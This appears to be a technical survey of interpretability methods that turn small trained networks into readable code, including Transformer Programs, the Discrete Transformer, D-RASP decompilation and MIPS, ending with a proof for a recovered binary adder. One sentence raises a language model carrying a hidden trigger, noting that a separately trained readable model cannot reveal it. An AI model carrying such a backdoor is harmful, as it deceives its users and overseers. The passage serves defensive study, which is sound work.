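Many of the extra lines come from the network having found a different method. In a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, one head checks for a 1 when filling an early position and for a 4 when filling a later one. If it finds the number, it makes that number a more likely answer. The program sorts by combining many such adjustments, which works for short lists but barely resembles any textbook sorting algorithm.

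Friedman and colleagues showed that the architecture could represent a short reversal program but training didn't find it. With sequences of up to 16 tokens, three networks trained from random weights got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set all the attention choices and the MLP's inputs by hand and trained the rest, accuracy was 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When they instead started only the MLP's inputs at random, the networks still reached about 95%. When they started only the second head's choice of variables at random, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%. Training seems to have particular trouble finding the right attention choices.

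### What accuracy scores hide

Friedman and colleagues scored individual tokens, which makes some programs look much better than they are. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 such networks on nine tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was right. Their best program for ranking by frequency got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of whole answers. For adding two numbers, the figures were 75% and 3%.

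Lee and colleagues also found a counting program that was perfect on its test set, but an automated search for counterexamples found an input it got wrong, seven copies of the number 4. The code shows that the program correctly counts seven but returns 6, because no training example had 7 as its answer and so 7 isn't among the outputs it can choose from. This suggested adding training examples with larger counts. After they did so and retrained five networks of the same design, all five were right on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs.

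Ranking by frequency was much harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to the last stage, where a classifier adds up a score for each possible answer:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The number of 4s, correctly counted as four | −8.58 | −1.45 |
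| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The count is right, but the classifier uses it in a way that favours the wrong answer. This explains one error on one input. The program has 2,145 lines and 96 learned heads and MLPs, and although Lee and colleagues could read every line, they did not recover its overall algorithm.

Annealing causes losses of its own. At one point in training, an addition network that still mixed its options got 90.5% of whole answers right. The program extracted from it then, with every choice made discrete, got 14.2%, so the network evidently relied partly on the mixture. By the end of training, the network had adapted to discrete choices but got only 56.1% right.

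*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) proposed several improvements, including a smoother transition from mixtures to discrete choices. When Lee and colleagues tried their own version of these changes on the frequency task, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%. The smoother transition has worked better as part of a different architecture.

### Numbers instead of categories

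In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed this architecture, the Discrete Transformer, specifically for symbolic regression. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another. The MLPs are split into small units that each normally read two numbers and output one. At the end, the network takes a weighted sum of all the numbers. As in Transformer Programs, annealing gradually turns mixtures into discrete choices.

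Zhang and colleagues extract the heads and the MLPs separately. They test whether each head always copies from a fixed distance, such as one position back, or copies the largest or smallest number among the last few. Heads that fit neither pattern did not affect the final answer on their benchmark. For each small MLP, they record inputs and outputs and give them to PySR, a symbolic regression program that improves a population of formulas by mutation and selection. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula and dropping variables with tiny weights.

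One task is the parity of the last two bits, $x$ and $x'$. The extracted code copies the previous bit and computes

$$m = 3.57\,(x - 0.41)(x' - 0.41) - 0.61.$$

The output is $-0.56m + 0.17x + 0.17x'$ (two heads copied the same bit, and their weights are combined here). Multiplying this out gives $0.99x + 0.99x' - 2.00xx' + 0.01$. Rounding the coefficients to whole numbers gives $x + x' - 2xx'$, the formula that Zhang and colleagues report. It reproduces XOR exactly:

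| $x$ | $x'$ | XOR | $x + x' - 2xx'$ | Before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −0.01 |

The formula adds the bits and subtracts 2 when both are 1. The formulas $(x - x')^2$ and $|x - x'|$ give the same four answers, so all three fit the data equally well.

The program for a running total modulo 3 is much less clear. If $s$ is the previous answer plus the new number, the extracted code amounts to roughly

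$$0.155s - 0.53\left(\frac{1.25}{s + 0.59} + \frac{1.05}{s - 2.53} - 1.69\right).$$

| $s$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Remainder after dividing by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If every number is 0, 1 or 2, then $s$ is never more than 4, and the program is always correct after rounding. But the formula is just a curve that passes through five points, and it contains no general rule for remainders. MIPS found `(b + a) % 3` for the same task, probably because its search included a remainder operation, while PySR worked mainly with the four basic arithmetic operations. The algorithm that symbolic regression finds depends partly on the operations it can use.

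### Where the Discrete Transformer succeeds and fails

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 29 tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. They left out those, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules PySR's usual operations can't express. Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20. The other four were:

| Task | Accuracy of the extracted program | MIPS |
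|---|---|---|
| Adding binary numbers | 0.99 | Solved |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 0.98 | Not solved |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 (`div_3`) | 0.67 | Not solved |
| Motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`) | 0.02 | Not solved |

By Zhang and colleagues' count, MIPS solves 21 of the 24, so the two methods perform about equally well on these tasks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average and the height of a falling object, and its programs had typical errors of less than 0.01. MIPS can't handle these tasks because it requires whole numbers or bits.

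The Discrete Transformer's two worst failures occurred because the networks hadn't learned the tasks. Their mean squared error in training was 0.22 for `div_3` and 112 for `magnetic`. MIPS, by contrast, starts with networks that work but sometimes can't turn them into code. Constraining a transformer makes it easier to interpret but harder to train, as Lee and colleagues also found.

Some of the solved tasks are easier than they sound. For running totals and running parity, the network receives the earlier answers along with the inputs, so finding the parity of a whole list takes only one XOR, between the previous answer and the next bit. The networks in *ALTA*, which failed on longer strings, did not receive earlier answers. The extracted programs also fetch the next input from exactly nine positions back, which works because every training list had ten numbers but would fetch the wrong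 number from a list of 20.

The researcher also has to choose how many numbers each small MLP reads. Finding the parity of three bits failed with two inputs per MLP and worked almost perfectly with three. With four, it worked less precisely because the regression had more formulas to search. Larger networks tend to produce redundant code. In a four-layer network, the program for adding two numbers had 78 lines, which a penalty on the weights of the final sum reduced to 22.

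### The price of a readable network

A program extracted from a constrained network describes that network. An ordinary transformer trained on the same data may do something else, and Zhang and colleagues' own experiments show how easily the method changes. Their network for finding the larger of two numbers normally uses an MLP, with the formula $x' + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - x')$. When they removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to copy the larger number directly. In the spring task, the network normally computes

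$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t.$$

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two answers from the network, it found $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Substituting the first formula into itself shows that the two formulas are equivalent. In each case, the training data stayed the same and the designer's restrictions determined which algorithm the network found.

The same concern applies less strongly to MIPS, which uses ordinary recurrent networks but picks the smallest one that works. A larger network trained in the usual way might store its variables differently or solve the task another way.

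Zhang and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage because a scientist who wants a law of a particular form can build that form into the architecture and test whether it fits the data. They present the Discrete Transformer as a controlled setting for studying extraction and acknowledge that it lacks some of an ordinary transformer's abilities. For example, collecting information from many positions may require more layers as the input grows.

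Friedman and colleagues argue that explaining a network after training takes a great deal of manual work, and that the results are often incomplete and sometimes misleading. A Transformer Program is exactly equivalent to its network, so people can step through it with an ordinary debugger. If it performs well enough, they can use it instead of an opaque model and don't need a separate explanation.

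Whether it performs well enough depends on the task. Friedman and colleagues' program scored 76.1 on a standard measure of recognising names in news articles, while an ordinary transformer scored 70.5. The program's code showed, for example, that a preceding "at" or "In" makes a name more likely to be a place than an organisation. On four text classification tasks, the two kinds of model scored within about three percentage points of each other. But on three of the four, a simple method that ignores word order came within 1.2 points of the program, so these tasks are a poor test of an algorithm. Ordinary transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the gap grew to more than 50 points with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues also concede that a program for a complex task may be better understood as a collection of readable features than as one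 readable algorithm.

Michaud and colleagues have another reason to accept a specially chosen network. They hope to discover algorithms that nobody has written down, and they need the network only to find the program. People can then check the program and run it without the network, so it doesn't matter whether other networks would have solved the task in the same way.

These are good reasons to build readable networks for new tasks, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. But readable networks don't help someone who has to examine an existing model. If a company suspects that its language model contains a hidden trigger, training a second, readable model won't reveal whether the first one has it.

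## Can an ordinary trained transformer be rewritten as a short program?

Huang and colleagues' method works on existing GPT-2-type transformers with ordinary weights. They rewrite the whole network as a program that gives exactly the same output, then keep shortening the program as long as its answers still match the network's. So far they have applied the method only to small networks, each trained on a single task such as sorting a list. Most of the resulting programs have ten lines or fewer.

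### One attention head, four tables

The programs are written in D-RASP, short for "decompiled RASP". It has the same basic operations as RASP, but a selector holds a score for each pair of positions instead of "true" or "false". `aggregate` adds up the selectors it receives and converts the totals into weights using the same exponential formula as a real attention head. D-RASP can therefore describe any head exactly, including one that spreads its attention unevenly over many positions.

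Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the token and the position. Call these vectors $t_i$ and $p_i$ at position $i$. The network multiplies them by two embedding matrices, $E$ and $P$, and adds the results, so the residual stream starts out as $Et_i + Pp_i$. If $M$ is the product of a head's query and key matrices, the score that position $i$ gives to position $s$ in the first layer is

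$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top M\,(Et_s + Pp_s) = t_i^\top(E^\top M E)\,t_s + t_i^\top(E^\top M P)\,p_s + p_i^\top(P^\top M E)\,t_s + p_i^\top(P^\top M P)\,p_s .$$

There are four terms because the query and the key each have a token part and a position part. Each matrix in brackets is a table that anyone can calculate from the weights:

| Selector | Rows (query) | Columns (key) | What one entry gives |
|---|---|---|---|
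| $E^\top M E$ | Tokens | Tokens | The score "a" gives to "b" |
| $E^\top M P$ | Tokens | Positions | The score "a" gives to position 3 |
| $P^\top M E$ | Positions | Tokens | The score position 5 gives to "b" |
| $P^\top M P$ | Positions | Positions | The score position 5 gives to position 3 |

The size of the tables does not depend on the width of the residual stream. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the first table has 26 rows and 26 columns whether the stream has 16 dimensions or 256. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a formula for every dimension, and a single dimension rarely means anything on its own.

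The complete program for a network with one layer and one head is short (condensed here from 13 lines):

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, token)
a2 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
prediction = softmax(project(token) + project(pos)
             + project(a1) + project(a2) + project(m))
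```

Here `a1` holds the share of attention on each token, and `a2` holds the share on each position. The MLP computes `m` from all four variables. `project` converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

### One variable for every path

In deeper networks, each head copies every variable from the layers below, and each copy is a new variable. For example, one variable might hold the tokens after they are moved by head 1 of the first layer and then by head 3 of the second. Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that the residual stream is always a weighted sum of these variables, so the program's output equals the network's.

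GPT-2 normalises each vector by dividing it by its own standard deviation, so the score no longer splits into separate terms. The proof by Huang and colleagues therefore assumes that a constant can replace the standard deviation on all inputs with a negligible effect on the output. The translation is exact only for networks that meet this condition.

The program is also far too long to read. By Huang and colleagues' formula, the program for a network with four layers and four heads per layer has 331,700 lines. The number of variables grows from 2 at the start to 11 after the first layer, then to 56, 281 and 1,406 after the next three. Each head in the fourth layer needs a selector for each of the 281 × 281 pairs of variables it can read.

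Their own count is much larger, 16,201,616 lines, because they also split each MLP into functions of one variable. These are easier to read, but a function of several variables isn't generally a sum of one-variable functions. The 16-million-line version is therefore a starting point for simplification, not the exact translation they prove.

### From sixteen million lines to three

To simplify the program, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to every connection in the network and train the gates by gradient descent. The training minimises

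$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original},\ \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections kept}),$$

where the first term measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities are from the original's. A closed gate replaces whatever passed through the connection with a learned constant, which is the same at every position. The same training finds the constants for normalisation. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter and usually less accurate program.

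The researchers never write out all 16 million lines. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, where each connection stands for many lines. They then split what is left into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual selectors. They try many values of $\lambda$ and keep the shortest program with at least 90% match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer.

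The last step replaces learned matrices and functions with named ones, called primitives, from a library. The primitive `k == q`, for instance, is a matrix with 10,000 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each token attends only to copies of itself.

For the task of finding the most common letter in a string, this leaves three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate([], token)
logits1    = project(a1, same token; special tokens: nothing)
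prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The input "o b r o" comes with the token BOS in front and a separator, SEP, at the end. The empty brackets in the first line mean that there is no selector, so all six tokens get the same weight. The second line multiplies the shares of ordinary letters by 10,000 and ignores those of BOS and SEP:

| | o | b | r | BOS | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a1` | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
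| `logits1` | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 0 | 0 |

"o" has the highest score, which is correct. The exception for special tokens matters for a string like "b", where BOS, "b" and SEP each have a share of 1/3. The translation of a one-layer network starts at 56 lines and simplifies to the same three lines.

### Copying a string

A second network learned to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. It has two layers with one head each, and its program is:

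```
s1      = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
a1      = aggregate(s1, token)
s2      = select(q=token, k=a1, k == q; special tokens: k == BOS)
a2      = aggregate(s2, token)
logits1 = project(a2, same token; special tokens: nothing)
logits2 = project(a fixed preference for EOS)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines store at every position the token that comes just before it. For the input 1, 3, 4, 2, the position of the 3 stores a 1, the position of the 4 stores a 3, and SEP stores a 2. The next two lines find the position whose stored token equals the latest token, and copy the token found there:

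| Latest token | Where the stored token matches | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | The 1, which stores BOS | 1 |
| 1 | The 3, which stores 1 | 3 |
| 3 | The 4, which stores 3 | 4 |
| 4 | The 2, which stores 4 | 2 |
| 2 | SEP, which stores 2 | EOS |

In the last row the head fetches SEP, which adds nothing to any score, so the fixed preference for EOS (the token that ends the sequence) determines the output. If the input contained two 3s, the head would match both and mix the tokens that follow them.

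This pair of steps is known as an induction head. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had already proposed it as the mechanism for this task, and the extracted program confirms that prediction for a trained network.

When only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique, a program has to match two tokens at a time. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from one such network at two stages of training. After 3,300 steps, the network compared the two tokens with separate selectors and added the scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable with a dimension for every possible triple. The mechanism had kept changing even though accuracy on the longest inputs was almost the same at both stages, 99.8% and then 99.7%.

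### Rules that a person still has to find

The copying program is unusual because every operation except the fixed preference has a name from the library. Across all the programs that Huang and colleagues publish, library primitives replace 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are still learned matrices and functions, though the method pushes the matrices towards zeros and whole numbers.

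The sorting program, for example, has five lines, but one of them contains a learned table with a score for every pair of about 150 numbers, more than 22,000 entries. Huang and colleagues plotted the table and saw that the highest scores for each number go to numbers slightly larger than it. For the input 10, 15, 4, 9, the network starts with the smallest number, 4. It then attends mostly to 9, the next larger number, and so on up to 15. An MLP turns this spread of attention into a single choice, or into EOS if no larger number exists. This method suits output that appears one number at a time, and is quite different from the Tracr program that counts smaller numbers. But the rule "attend to the next larger number" is a human interpretation of the plot, and the code contains only the table.

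The same is true of a network that learned correctly nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one, and at most four open at once. It had to list the tokens that could come next. Its four-line program calculates the shares of "a", "b" and BOS and passes them to an MLP. From samples of the MLP's inputs and outputs, Huang and colleagues inferred three rules:

- "a" may follow if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of BOS.
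- "b" may follow if "a" has the larger share.
- The string may end if the shares are equal.

BOS occurs exactly once, so its share is one divided by the number of tokens, including BOS. After "aab", the shares are 1/4 for BOS, 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". One bracket is open, so "a" and "b" are both allowed and the string can't end yet.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a handwritten program for the same language. The program checks that the number of open brackets stays between zero and four at every earlier position and is zero at the end. The extracted rules use only the current totals. This is enough for the network's task, because it was trained only on valid beginnings, but the rules would wrongly accept "ba" as a complete string.

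The library can bias the results too, much as the choice of operations does in symbolic regression. One of its primitives selects every third position, which suits a task that interleaves three strings, and one of its functions applies only to strings of 0s and 1s. Huang and colleagues also suggest adding new primitives after inspecting a function by eye. A match with the library therefore partly reflects how well its designers guessed. The pruned programs don't depend on these guesses, because the library is used only after pruning.

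### Short programs and long inputs

The length generalisation conjecture gave researchers a reason to expect short programs in some networks and not in others. Proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, it links success on longer inputs to short programs in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Yang and colleagues describe the conjecture as an "if and only if". The 
paper also used the conjecture to improve training on parity and addition, and obtained the first transformers trained from scratch that generalised strongly to longer inputs on these tasks.

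*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves a version of the conjecture. It uses C-RASP, whose programs count how often a condition has held so far and compare the counts, as in "more a's than b's". If a task has such a program, an idealised training procedure is guaranteed to produce a transformer that works at every length. The theorem also helps explain why transformers handle some simple languages much better than others, even though their weights could express all of them. But as Yang and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds in the limit and doesn't specify how long the training strings must be.

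Others doubt that we can learn much about training from short programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large network with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so a task isn't easy to learn just because a short program for it exists. Its theory predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn to compute the parity of a whole string, even though RASP-L has no short program for that task.

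All this work related the programs people could write for a task to the answers networks gave, but nobody had checked whether the successful networks ran anything like those programs.

### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as nested brackets. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on long inputs. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right.

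| Best network for each task | Number of tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalises | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, doesn't generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, generalises | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, doesn't generalise | 3 | 0 |

The totals slightly overstate the link. Three of the nine decompiled languages need no attention, and one of those three consists of strings of 1s, so its program is a constant. Among the failures, two networks hadn't fully learned their tasks, so there was little reason to expect a neat program in either. The addition network got only 50% of inputs right even at the lengths it had trained on, and the parity network got 93.9%.

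Comparisons within a task are more convincing. On the task of counting from one number up to another, two networks with one layer and four heads both answered every input of up to 50 tokens correctly. They differed only in the learning rate, which sets the step size in gradient descent. Huang and colleagues could decompile the network trained with the lower rate, which got 94.8% of the longest inputs right. They couldn't simplify the other network, which got none of those inputs right. So the method can distinguish networks that behave identically on short inputs, even when they share a task and an architecture.

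The researchers also trained ten networks from different random weights for each of the eight successful tasks:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most common bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
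| Copy, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most common bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across 80 networks, generalisation was strongly associated with successful decompilation. In a plain-language summary from June 2026, Huang and colleagues write that networks that don't generalise "cannot be decompiled", but the table has at least three exceptions, two among the interleaved strings and one for reversal. Another three networks generalised but weren't successfully decompiled.

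Huang and colleagues extracted a short program for counting, yet nine of the ten networks failed on long inputs. This matters for the conjecture because a short program evidently makes generalisation possible without making it likely in any particular training run.

Success at 150 tokens also doesn't guarantee success at 1,000. If the correct C-RASP program is known to have at most a certain size, there are only finitely many candidates, so there must be some length beyond which no further test is needed. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate this length, even for programs that correspond to transformers with two layers. They show that a C-RASP program can encode an equation in whole numbers and accept only strings that solve it, where the number of x's in the string is the value of $x$. Deciding whether two such programs ever differ would then mean deciding whether any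 given equation has a solution, which is known to be impossible. If every number in the network has a fixed precision, as on real computers, a sufficient test length can be calculated, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

In one extracted program, for brackets nested at most two deep, the head gives "a" and "b" unequal weights, so the MLP has to compensate. The network has perfect accuracy on strings of up to 150 tokens, but Huang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2023) as suggesting that such imbalances can cause errors on much longer strings.

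### Programs compared with circuits

Ten networks trained to find the most common letter contained seven different circuits, but the same program described all ten. The program doesn't specify which layer or head does the averaging, so two networks can run it in different layers or heads. This fits the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that different circuits can carry out the same mechanism, and suggests that programs are better than circuits for comparing networks.

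D-RASP programs also cover more inputs than circuits drawn position by position. In the copying task, the token to copy can be anywhere in the string, so such a circuit would have to link the output to every earlier position, and a longer string would need a new diagram. The program replaces all these links with one `aggregate`. Each line of a program also specifies an operation, whereas a circuit shows which components matter but not what they do. When the operation is a learned table, a person still has to interpret it.

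The pruning uses a technique from circuit discovery and, like circuit discovery, may remove a second mechanism that does the same job. The program also contains new parts, since the constants behind the closed gates were trained later and Huang and colleagues refit the split MLPs to reproduce the original output. Still, the program's variables come from the network's weights, so it is more closely tied to the network than a guess that merely fits the network's answers. The evidence would be stronger if interchange interventions, which swap internal values between runs, confirmed that those variables play the same role in the unpruned network.

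### Is a 90% match enough?

The measure is strict in that a program matches on an input only if it agrees with the network at every scored position, so one wrong token in a copied string of 70 counts as a failure. Friedman and colleagues scored tokens individually, which is much less strict.

But the mismatches in the remaining 10% could be systematic. If all lengths up to 150 are equally common, a program that disagreed with the network on every input longer than 135 tokens would still match it on 90% of inputs. The programs are supposed to explain the network's behavior on long inputs, so reporting the match rate for each range of lengths would be more informative than a single average.

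Some of the published programs don't reach 90% in their final form. Huang and colleagues judge success after pruning, before they substitute primitives, and they allow each substitution to cost some accuracy. On average, substitution costs nothing, and the match stays at 95%. For one network that handles interleaved strings, however, it falls from 92% to 80%, and for one of the counting networks from 94% to 86%. The more readable version is then a noticeably worse description. (Both tasks also have another network whose final program matches on more than 90% of inputs.)

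For copying, the final program is right on 100% of inputs and the network on more than 99%, so the two should almost always agree, but the reported match is 94%. Perhaps the numbers come from different samples.

### What a failed decompilation means

Normalisation was the obstacle in the networks that Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile. Replacing the standard deviation with any constant changed too many answers. Such a network might still run a short program that uses normalisation in a way D-RASP couldn't express. To check, the researchers left normalisation in place and only pruned connections. Most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections, which supports the view that their computations are tangled, at least by this measure.

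Another cause is requiring the program to match the network on long inputs, where a network that doesn't generalise makes erratic mistakes. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, the match stayed close to zero. So some networks that fail on long inputs have a simple description on short ones, although that description doesn't explain the failures.

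The bracket task is the clearest example of why we shouldn't read too much into a failed decompilation. Huang and colleagues decompiled the networks for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12, but not the one for depth 3, although it was also perfect on every test. A short program for depth 3 exists, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules for depth 4 produces one. The failure doesn't show whether this network solves the task in a more complicated way than the networks for depths 2 and 4, or uses similar rules that the method couldn't isolate.

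Another language consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that contain at least one 0 and have only 2s after the last 0. C-RASP can't express this rule, so the theory predicts failure, but the network scored 100% at all lengths. Huang and colleagues suspect that their random test strings were too easy, since other researchers have found the task hard for transformers when the tests include difficult cases.

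In the slides for their talk, Huang and colleagues limit the method to networks that generalise to longer inputs and "actually internally implement RASP algorithms". Nobody can tell in advance whether a network meets these conditions. People can test the program that a successful decompilation produces, but when decompilation fails, they don't know whether the network has no short program or the method missed one.

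## What reasoning leads from recovered code to the logic of an algorithm?

Even when extraction succeeds, someone still has to work out what the code's variables stand for and why its steps give the right answer. Huang and colleagues, for example, had to plot their sorting network's table before they saw the rule "attend to the next larger number".

A binary adder is simple enough to follow the reasoning from a table to a proof. Michaud and colleagues recovered one with MIPS, their method for turning small recurrent networks into Python code. The network had learned from examples to add ten-bit numbers.

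### From clusters to rules

The network reads one bit of each number at a time, starting with the ones place. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its two-dimensional hidden states and found four tight clusters, which MIPS treated as two bits. In the labelling that gave the shortest program, one bit is the digit the network has just output and the other is the carry.

Other labels would work too. For example, one bit could be the carry and the other could record whether the three bits in the column (the two input bits and the incoming carry) include both a 0 and a 1. The program would still be correct, but it would need an extra XOR to get each output digit, making it longer and harder to recognise as an adder.

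Four states and four possible pairs of input bits give 16 transitions. The previous output digit has no effect on what comes next, which leaves eight. Here $s$ and $t$ are the input bits, $c$ is the incoming carry, $y$ is the output digit and $c'$ is the outgoing carry:

| $s$ | $t$ | $c$ | $y$ | $c'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
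| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program could simply list these rows. Joining the four rows where $y$ is 1 with "or" gives a correct formula, but it has twelve conditions and no obvious pattern. The table becomes much simpler once someone notices that swapping $s$, $t$ and $c$ never changes the result, so only the number of 1s matters:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
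|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $c'$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The output digit is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, which is the XOR of the three bits. The carry is 1 if at least two of the bits are 1. MIPS looks for this kind of symmetry automatically, and its program contains both rules (slightly condensed here, with `^` for XOR):

```
a = b = 0
for i in range(10):
    a, b = b ^ s[i] ^ t[i], b + s[i] + t[i] > 1
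    output(a)
```

The loop uses the same two rules at all ten positions because MIPS extracted it from a recurrent network, which applies the same function at every step. A transformer can have a separate rule for each position, as in one of the programs by Friedman and colleagues. An adder extracted from such a transformer might contain ten pairs of formulas, and someone would have to notice that the pairs were all the same.

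### From rules to an invariant

The program still doesn't explain why these two rules add numbers. The explanation starts with the small table above. Reading $c'$ and $y$ together as a two-digit binary number gives 00, 01, 10 and 11, which are 0, 1, 2 and 3. These are the numbers of 1s in the column, so

$$s + t + c = y + 2c'.$$

No line of the program contains this equation. To find it, a reader has to treat the bits as quantities instead of truth values and see that the outgoing carry is worth 2. The equation also lets the reader interpret the four clusters more simply, as the four possible totals of a column.

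The remaining step is to get from one column to whole numbers. A bit at position $i$ is worth $2^i$, counting from 0. After the program has processed $i$ positions, the following invariant holds:

$$\sum_{j<i} 2^j (s_j + t_j) = \sum_{j<i} 2^j y_j + 2^i c_i.$$

The sum of the input bits so far, weighted by place value, equals the output so far plus $2^i$ times the carry. The carry is the part of the sum that the program hasn't written yet.

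The proof is by induction. Before the first position, both sums are empty and the carry is 0, so both sides are 0. Now suppose the equation holds after $i$ positions. The next column adds $2^i(s_i + t_i)$ to the left side. Adding the same amount to the right side, and then using the equation for a single column, gives

$$\sum_{j<i} 2^j y_j + 2^i (s_i + t_i + c_i) = \sum_{j<i} 2^j y_j + 2^i (y_i + 2c_{i+1}) = \sum_{j<i+1} 2^j y_j + 2^{i+1} c_{i+1},$$

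which is the right side of the invariant for $i + 1$ positions.

For 3 + 1, the input bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, with the ones place first:

| Position | $s$, $t$, $c$ | $y$ | $c'$ | Inputs so far | Output so far plus weighted carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 8 × 0 = 4 |

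The output digits 0, 0, 1 represent the number 4. At the end of the ten-position loop, the invariant becomes "sum of the inputs = output + 1,024 × final carry". The program discards the final carry, so its answer is right only if that carry is 0. For example, it returns 0 for 1,023 + 1. Almost half of all pairs of ten-bit numbers overflow. The proof doesn't depend on the number 10, so it covers a loop of any length.

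### Why a true statement may not be enough

Invariants are harder to find than to check. A natural first guess for the adder is that after $i$ positions, the output contains the last $i$ binary digits of the sum. This is true at every step and close to what a user wants to know, but proving it by induction also requires a statement about the carry. After the first position of 3 + 1, the output is 0 and the carry is 1. If the carry were changed to 0, the guess would still be true after this position, since 4 is 100 in binary and ends in 0. But the next output digit would be 1 instead of 0, making the guess false.

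An invariant therefore has to be strong enough as well as true, as *Quokka* (2025) also emphasises. *Quokka* notes that researchers have been trying to find loop invariants automatically for more than four decades.

Language models have recently made much of this work easier. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering used Anthropic's Claude models to write invariants and proofs for 37 complex algorithms in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026). Before attempting a proof, their software tests each proposed invariant on random inputs in three ways. It checks whether the invariant is ever false during a real run. It also alters states from real runs, as in the example with the changed carry, looking for cases where the invariant holds before a step but not after it. It then drops individual clauses to see whether the proof needs them.

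Wesselink and colleagues obtained many of their proofs within hours or a few days. One is for the Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm, which tests whether a network stays connected when any two of its points are removed. People still approved the description of each algorithm and the statement of what it should do, then mostly supervised and occasionally suggested a strategy.

For the adder, the work divides roughly like this:

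| Reasoning | In the adder | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of variables | Reading the clusters as an output digit and a carry | MIPS, for small recurrent networks |
| Compression of tables into rules | Replacing eight rows with XOR and "at least two" | MIPS |
| Recognition of repetition | Using one pair of rules at every position | Built into a recurrent network; otherwise often a person |
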